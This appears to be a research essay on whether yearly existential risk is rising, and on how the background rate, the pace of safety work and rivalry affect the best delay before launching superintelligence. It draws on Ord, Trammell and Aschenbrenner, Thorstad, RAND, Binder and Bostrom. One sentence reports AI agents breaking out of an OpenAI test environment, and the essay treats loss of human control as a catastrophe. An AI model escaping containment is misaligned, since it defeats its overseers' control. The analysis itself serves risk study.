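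These are rough personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are only meant to show the right order of magnitude, and a tenfold rise is one order of magnitude. For the 1 in 6, Ord also assumed that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce the danger. He thought the risk would be about twice as high without them.

He expects the dangerous period to last only a handful of centuries. At 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and less than a 3% chance of lasting twenty. So either people reduce the risk or it eventually destroys them. This is a good argument that such a high risk can't last, but it isn't evidence that people will reduce it.

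### What Ord changed in 2024

Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reassessed the four largest risks four years after his book came out. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

Climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, which many of the most severe predictions had assumed. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of warming they thought likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made very low warming less likely too, but the risk of extinction depends only on the worst outcomes.

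Nuclear risk rose because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war and a new arms race looked likely. A foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had also stopped funding it. Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because nobody knew of a scientifically established way for an all-out war with existing arsenals to kill everyone, but larger arsenals could change that.

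Covid-19 gave him reasons for both hope and worry about pandemics. Several vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected one to take at least a couple of years. He had expected countries to unite against a clear common threat, but they did so for only a few months. Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

Ord's reasons for optimism about AI have held up worst. He noted that the leading systems in 2024 were language models, which weren't inherently agents and might level off near human ability because they learned from human writing. Developers have since built agents on top of them, including the ones that broke out of an OpenAI test environment in July 2026. AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed. Ord also worried that competition between large companies would lead to riskier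 releases, and welcomed governments' new interest in AI safety.

### Richer societies may buy safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic reason for a hump in 2020. The philosopher David Thorstad, a leading critic of the time-of-perils hypothesis, sets out the model in *High risk, low reward*. Society divides its workers between making consumer goods and making itself safer. If *C* is the output of consumer goods and *H* the output of safety, the hazard rate is

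δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β),

where δ̄, ε and β are constants. With ε and β both equal to 1, doubling consumption doubles the rate, and quadrupling safety at the same time brings it down to half its original level.

As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so it becomes worthwhile to move workers into safety work. Risk rises while society is fairly poor and later falls towards zero. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. Aschenbrenner proved that humanity could then have a real chance of lasting billions of years, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and ε is not much larger than β.

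In their later paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make technology itself the source of danger. They begin without any safety policy and let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology *A*. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, the time spent crossing a small step dA is dA/Ȧ. Adding up the hazard over all steps gives

∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Suppose humanity takes 100 years to get through a dangerous stage of technological development, with a catastrophe rate of 0.2% a year. The yearly rates add up to 0.2, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. If humanity gets through in 50 years at the same yearly rate, the chance is 9.5%. Faster progress can raise the yearly rate in the short run, by bringing more dangerous technology sooner, and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

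This benefit depends on future technology being safer. If the hazard never falls towards zero, the integral is infinite and a catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. A catastrophe is also eventually certain if technology stagnates permanently at a positive hazard, though at 0.01% a year the average wait would be 10,000 years.

### When policy responds

Next, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let society trade consumption for safety. Each year it consumes a share *x* of what its technology could provide and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard rate becomes

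δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

with β greater than α, and both positive. Better technology always adds danger if *x* stays the same, but a society can reduce the total hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all its growth on safety.

A planner who weighs these costs and benefits makes no sacrifices at first, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner starts making sacrifices, and the hazard falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Economic studies generally support a value above 1.

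In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, which starts in 1949, the rate has reached about 0.1% today and peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. They chose the inputs to match Stern's figure and to put the peak around mid-century, so the model doesn't predict either one.

The hump in this example is also long. The rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, over centuries in which the rate is falling.

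They also calculate the effect of jumping ten years ahead in technology today. The jump would immediately raise the yearly rate from 0.1% to about 0.12%, but it would also raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk. The change in the yearly rate alone would therefore be a misleading measure of the jump's effect on safety.

The result can reverse if policy doesn't respond to technology. In one example, safety improves on a fixed schedule, and the hazard at time *t* is A/(1 + t)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 14%. If *A* grows as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the chance is zero.

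Transition risk also changes the result. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the pace of progress, so that doubling the pace multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ. Doubling the pace also halves the time spent at each level of technology, so without a change in policy the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). It falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. A race to build superintelligence could fit the last case, since developers in a hurry may skip safety work.

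Optimal policy makes acceleration safer here too. Once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the inputs from the paper's illustration. But the model assumes one safety measure can protect against several new technologies. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but much less so for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

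### Thorstad's case against the time of perils

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that people who believe risk is very high have given poor reasons for expecting it to fall. They blame new technology for today's danger, and future technology will be more powerful, so their reasoning seems to imply that the rate will keep rising.

He cares about the question because the answer affects how much good people can do by reducing existential risk. If every century carries a 20% risk, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century to that expectation. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, the same cut adds about 160 centuries. If it stays at 20% for twenty centuries before dropping, the cut adds about three. The benefit is large only if the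 period of danger is short and the risk then falls enormously.

Sagan and Ord hope that growing wisdom will bring this about, but Thorstad replies that they say little about how. He doesn't think unity between nations would be nearly enough. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most about twenty times as much reason as one of them to prevent extinction. Greater patience wouldn't solve the problem either, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

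The twentyfold limit accounts for how much a united humanity would care about the future, but not for what it could do to reduce risk. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says that avoiding destruction wouldn't be very hard if humanity acted as a single player, because it could simply develop its powers more carefully. At present, a country that holds back has to worry that another will create the same danger. Ending that competition could reduce risk a great deal even if nobody cared more about the future than they do now. But Ord also says that humanity's wisdom has grown only falteringly, if at all, so this is a reason to think risk could fall, but not to expect that it will.

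*High risk, low reward* also objects to the economic argument. In Aschenbrenner's first model, the danger comes from consumption, but the largest risks on most lists come from technologies such as AI and genetic engineering. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord himself thinks that developing such a system would be a bad idea. The benefits of safety go to the whole world and to future generations, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

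Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The complaint about consumption no longer applies, because technology now raises the hazard directly, but the other complaints still do. The model assumes that more spending can always buy more safety, and the asteroid example calls this into question. It also assumes a sensible planner, and they admit that a bad enough policy failure could overturn their conclusions. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its income, although they think the true total is much larger.

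The weak preparations after Covid-19 are evidence for Thorstad's view. Rich countries had just lost many lives and a great deal of money to a pandemic, so if the economic argument is right, they should have been most likely to buy protection then.

Settling other planets might also end the time of perils, because one disaster would be less likely to kill everyone. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 a century, so removing them would hardly change his total of 1 in 6. It is much less clear whether distance would protect people from hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease.

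The largest gap in Thorstad's case is AI, which he sets aside in a footnote as too complicated to cover. Bostrom has suggested that superintelligence could put civilisation under the control of a single actor able to manage every other risk. If humanity survived the launch, this would produce a sudden, large fall in risk, which gradual improvements in wisdom can't produce. The same event could lock in bad values, in which case the rate of extinction would fall because humanity had already suffered a different existential catastrophe.

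Thorstad is right that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a safe future. Risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% a century to 0.1%, and none of the proposed causes would clearly produce such a fall. But the dispute is mostly about later centuries. The yearly rate is rising today if it will keep rising forever, and also if it is climbing to a peak or a spike. Someone who rejects the time of perils because they think technology will only become more dangerous should agree with Ord that risk is rising this decade.

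### Direct judgements of the trend

In 2022, the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks. The resulting report from the research organisation RAND, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade.

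They expected the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to rise, the risk from supervolcanoes to stay constant, and the risk from asteroids to stay constant or fall as detection improved. They marked the risk from AI as "increasing" in a summary table, but wrote elsewhere that the uncertainty was too large to determine the change with any confidence.

The assessment indicates whether risks are rising or falling but gives no yearly rates for the total, so it can't show whether the rise is 5% or fivefold. It also covers disasters that would only set civilisation back. That probably explains why Willis and colleagues rated climate risk as rising in the same year that Ord rated it as falling. The damage from warming is growing, but the extreme warming that might threaten humanity's survival has become less likely.

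Their search for published studies ended in September 2023, before most of the evidence on current AI. They expected AI's most important effects to include making nuclear war and pandemics more likely. Since then, an AI model has matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, and AI agents have become much better at cyberattacks. The treaty that limited American and Russian warheads has also expired. Their entry for AI would now deserve more confidence, at least for catastrophes. Nothing since 2023 gives a strong reason to reverse their entry for nuclear war.

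More recent statements agree but add little evidence. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) calls these risks "rapidly increasing" in its introduction but gives no rates. The 2022 forecasting tournament is more informative. The superforecasters' answers imply that the yearly risk of extinction rises roughly twelvefold after 2030, though that ratio is unreliable.

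### A higher estimate without a greater danger

An estimate can rise because the hazard has grown, because people have learned about a hazard that already existed, or because a dangerous transition now looks closer. Ord makes part of this distinction when he discusses the climate. He says that cutting emissions reduced the risk, while better knowledge of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide showed that the risk had always been lower than people feared.

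Imagine a forecaster whose estimate for the coming year rises from 0.1% in 2020 to 0.4% in 2026:

| Part of the estimate | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known background dangers | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| A danger that existed in 2020 but was unknown then | 0 | 0.01% |
| Launch of superintelligence (7% risk if it happens) | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| **Total** | **0.10%** | **0.40%** |

The known dangers have grown by a third. The newly discovered danger hasn't grown, so the forecaster should add 0.01% to the 2020 figure too before comparing the years. Most of the increase comes from the last row, where the chance of a launch within the year has risen from 1% to 5%. That is a real rise in the yearly rate, although the launch itself is no more dangerous than before.

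New knowledge about the past can even make the present look safer by comparison. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American commanders didn't know that the Soviet submarine they were forcing to the surface carried a nuclear torpedo. Learning this later was a reason to raise the estimate of the risk in 1962, which makes the estimated rise since then smaller, or the fall larger.

Ord's figures for the two centuries largely avoid this problem, because he estimated both with the same knowledge. But he already knew what had been invented in the earlier century and mostly had to guess what would be invented in the later one.

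### The direction of each risk

The table brings together the trends for the main sources of risk:

| Source | Direction of the yearly rate | Main reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably up over the past decade, but below the 1980s | More tension and fewer treaties, with smaller arsenals than in the Cold War | Moderate |
| Engineered pandemics | Probably up | More people have the skills, and AI helps them more | Moderate for epidemics, weak for extinction |
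| AI short of superintelligence | Probably up | Abilities are spreading faster than organisations can fix weaknesses | Moderate for smaller harms, weak for extinction |
| Launch of superintelligence | Up | The launch looks closer | Depends on forecasts of AI progress |
| Permanent stagnation | Unclear | AI can replace missing researchers but could also help a regime last | Very weak |

By Ord's estimates, doubling the nuclear risk would add 0.1 percentage points to the total risk for the century, while raising the AI risk from 10% to 11% would add 1 point. Whether the total is rising therefore depends mainly on AI and pandemics. In 2024, Ord found no clear direction for either risk. Evidence since then suggests that both have risen, although in a laboratory trial AI helped novices less than experts had predicted.

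The background rate is therefore probably rising, but nobody can say by how much. The total is probably rising faster, because the yearly chance of a superintelligence launch is rising too.

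## How the yearly rate affects the case for delaying superintelligence

If launching superintelligence is dangerous, delaying it gives researchers time to make it safer. But each year of delay also exposes the world to the background risk of extinction or permanent stagnation. How long to wait therefore depends on the size of that yearly risk and on how quickly safety work reduces the risk of a launch.

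### Binder's rule

Bostrom cites a very simple model of this trade-off, which Binder published in 2021. Let δ be the background rate, and suppose that safety work cuts the launch risk at a continuous rate k, so that the risk after t years is p(t) = p₀e^(−kt). A successful launch ends all later danger. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting slightly longer, by a time dt, lowers the launch risk by kp dt. It also adds a chance δ dt of catastrophe before the launch, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is δ(1 − p)dt. The best moment comes when the gain and the loss are equal, kp = δ(1 − p), or

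p = δ/(δ + k).

If the launch risk is higher than this, it is better to wait. If it is already lower, waiting only adds danger. The table uses a starting risk of 20% and a k of 10% a year, and counts from the day when somebody could first launch:

| Background rate | Launch risk at the best moment | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96.1% |
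| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84.0% |

Launching immediately would give an 80% chance in every row. Doubling δ shortens the best wait by about seven years, as long as δ is much smaller than k. Doubling the starting risk lengthens the wait by the same amount.

In this model, a constant background rate makes catastrophe certain in the end, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching superintelligence. A permanent ban could be safest only if the background rate would eventually fall towards zero without superintelligence.

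### What to count in the background rate

Permanent stagnation while waiting would also lose the future, so δ should include its yearly rate as well as that of extinction. If the extinction rate is 0.01% and the stagnation rate is 0.02%, δ is 0.03% and the best wait falls from 53 years to 42. δ should exclude temporary stalls, because humanity could still launch superintelligence afterwards. The launch risk must likewise include the chance that superintelligence leaves people alive but permanently locks in a terrible regime.

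The yearly chance that a pause becomes permanent also adds to δ. If that chance were 0.4%, on top of a background rate of 0.1%, the best wait would fall from 30 years to 14.

Forecasts of total extinction risk can't simply replace δ, because most of them include the risk from launching superintelligence. The 0.1% in the middle row comes from the Stern Review, which assumed it for its discount rate instead of estimating it from data on wars, diseases or technology. Later writers who adopt 0.1%, or choose a model's inputs to match it, don't provide independent support for it. If Ng is right that the figure is at least ten times too high, the best wait is 53 years or more.

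It is possible to check how much a wrong guess would cost. This table shows the chance of survival for each wait if the true rate turns out to be different:

| True background rate | Wait 8 years | Wait 30 years | Wait 53 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 90.3% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| 1% | 84.0% | 73.3% | 58.8% |

Waiting 30 years is nearly as good as waiting 53 if the yearly rate is very low, and far better if it is 1%. Even if all three rates were equally likely, 30 years would be the best of these waits, with an average chance of 89%.

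### If the rate is rising

The same condition applies when δ changes over time, but with the value of δ at launch. If δ starts at 0.1% and rises by 5% a year, the best wait shortens from 30 years to about 20. If it falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 60 years, because later years of waiting are much safer.

A sudden jump in the yearly rate can by itself determine the best time to launch superintelligence. If the rate will rise from 0.1% to 1% in twelve years, when some dangerous technology spreads, the best time to launch is at the jump, when the launch risk is 6%, because waiting is worthwhile until then but not at the new rate.

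The rises that forecasters expect have a smaller effect. The biosecurity experts' answers in Clancy's report imply an extra extinction risk of about 0.023% a year from about 2037. Adding this to a background rate of 0.01% a year more than triples the rate, but only shortens the best wait from 53 years to 41, so a long delay can still be best when the background rate is rising.

### How quickly safety improves

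The yearly rate at which launch risk falls, k, is at least as uncertain as the background rate. With a background rate of 0.1% and a starting launch risk of 20%, the best wait is about 80 years if k is a little over 1%, 30 years if it is 10%, and nine years if it is 50%. If k is only 0.1%, launching at once is best, because the background risk during any wait would outweigh the reduction in launch risk.

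*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a scenario from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at practically every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. The forecasters thought a system of outside safety assessments could cut the risk to about 40%.

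To reproduce that fall with a 12-month pause at the start, Gan has to assume that safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, or 64% a year. With that assumption and a starting risk of 20%, Binder's rule gives a best wait of about seven years for a background rate of 0.01%, five years for 0.1% and three years for 1%. A hundredfold increase in the background rate would then shorten the wait by less than five years. But the 8.3% comes from a few people's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

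Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can test that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", sums up the implication that a pause just before launch is more valuable than an equally long pause now.

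The best length for that last pause still depends on the background rate, δ. Suppose k is 50% for two years and 2% afterwards. The launch risk falls from 20% to 7.4% in those two years. If δ is 1%, it is best to launch then, but if δ is 0.1%, it is worth waiting another 22 years, even though safety is improving slowly.

A pause could also make the launch riskier. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving while a pause holds back AI, so AI could advance explosively once the pause ends. If this added more risk than the safety work removed, k would be negative, and waiting would increase both kinds of risk.

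### Competition

Binder's rule describes a single decision-maker, but a rival may launch first. Suppose that this has a chance a of happening each year, and that the rival's launch would carry a risk q. Being overtaken matters only if the rival is more careless, so the best launch risk becomes

p = (δ + aq)/(δ + a + k).

Suppose the yearly background risk (δ) is 0.1%, the risk from launching falls by 10% a year (k), a rival has a 10% chance of launching each year (a), and the risk from the rival's launch (q) stays at 20%. Launching then becomes better than waiting once the risk from one's own launch falls to 10.4%, and the best wait drops from 30 years to six and a half. If the rival's launch were always exactly as safe as one's own, the best wait would stay at 30 years, so competition shortens it here only because the rival's launch is expected to be less safe.

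In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the people who worry most about catastrophe and trust their rival's safeguards least have the strongest reason to race. If each side believes it is the careful one, both launch earlier than a single planner deciding for everyone would. A government that fears for its own survival may launch even sooner. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it may accept a 9% launch risk, when the background rate for humanity as a whole would justify a launch risk of only 1%.

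Very high risk can have the opposite effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that, above a certain risk of catastrophe, pausing becomes a state's best response to its rival, because winning a race isn't worth much if the winner's own system will probably destroy it. The threshold depends on how far ahead one of them is. But both governments have to believe the risk is that high, and expert estimates differ enormously.

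A rival also limits how long a careful developer can wait. In Gan's scenario, the leading country can delay for about a year before its rival catches up. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping each company's existential risk at, for example, 1% a month. With three companies, that cap would still allow a 30% chance of catastrophe within a year, about 300 times a background rate of 0.1%. Even so, if safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the fitted scenario, no policy could guarantee staying within both the limit on delay and a similar cap on risk.

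One plan would use the whole year's computing power for safety, then follow the original development path while continuing the safety work. It would satisfy both limits if research were at least 69% as productive. At that level, the total risk would be 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

### Counting people who die while waiting

Binder's rule maximises only the chance of a good outcome, so a success in 2080 counts as much as one in 2030, although billions of people alive today would die in between. Bostrom instead counts the years existing people can expect to live, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing.

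In his basic model, people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life. After a successful launch, the chance falls to 1 in 1,400 a year. If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after, the best launch risk is

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

With k at 10%, this is 19.4%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the best wait is therefore about three and a half months, compared with 30 years under Binder's rule at a background rate of 0.1%. Ordinary deaths matter so much here that the risk of extinction while waiting hardly affects the best wait. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 97%.

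However, the constant 2.5% exaggerates the urgency. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. This rate is much lower than 2.5% because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. Using 0.75% in the same formula gives a best launch risk of 6.3% and a wait of about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population would age in the meantime. The wait is then years rather than months, though still much shorter than 30 years.

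Bostrom's more detailed models keep the 2.5% but change the assumptions about what people value. If people care less about the distant future, the best wait is longer, because centuries of extra life then count for less against the danger of dying soon. If they expect a much better life after the launch, the best wait is usually shorter. The old and the sick have the most to lose from a delay, so giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch.

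### Would AI change the death rate first?

AI might change death rates before anyone launches superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks a large change would more likely be for the worse. Systems close to artificial general intelligence could help people make biological weapons, control swarms of drones, undermine political institutions or provoke a major war. They could also speed up medicine, but new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Most deaths come from ageing and disease, so AI's benefits outside medicine would do little to lower death rates quickly.

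A higher yearly rate does seem to shorten the best pause, but the effect is small in Bostrom's model. Doubling the death rate from 2.5% to 5% a year shortens the pause only modestly, though in a population of 8.2 billion it would mean about 200 million extra deaths every year, or twenty times the toll of COVID-19 in 2021. New dangers from AI matter more under Binder's rule, where even a rise in the extinction rate from 0.1% to 0.2% shortens the wait by seven years.

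Ordinary medical research is a partial substitute for superintelligence, because a breakthrough against ageing would weaken the case for an early launch. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then harm them about as much as waiting less than ten years does now.

### Objections to Bostrom's framework

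In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says that he is considering only existing people and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström doesn't think these caveats are enough, because policymakers and AI executives may treat the results as a reason to rush.

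For someone who values both existing people and future generations, the rate to use in Binder's rule is roughly a weighted average of the ordinary death rate and the background rate. With a death rate of 0.75% and a background rate of 0.1%, the wait is about 16 years if both groups count equally and about 25 years if future generations count nine times as much. The weight given to future generations can therefore change the answer as much as a large error in the background rate.

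Bostrom's formula also gives the same result for a 20% chance that everybody dies as for the certain death of a randomly chosen 20% of people, because the average loss of life for existing people is the same. A footnote in his paper allows the launch risk to mean the expected share of the population killed. But if 80% of people survived, they could have children and rebuild, while extinction would end human history. Many people would see the end of human history as a further loss, even if they cared mainly about those now alive.

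Häggström adds that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He suspects that most would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of a global catastrophe. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence. A majority could still impose the risk on everyone else, including children too young to vote. But without a requirement like this, a few people could decide what risk to take with billions of lives.
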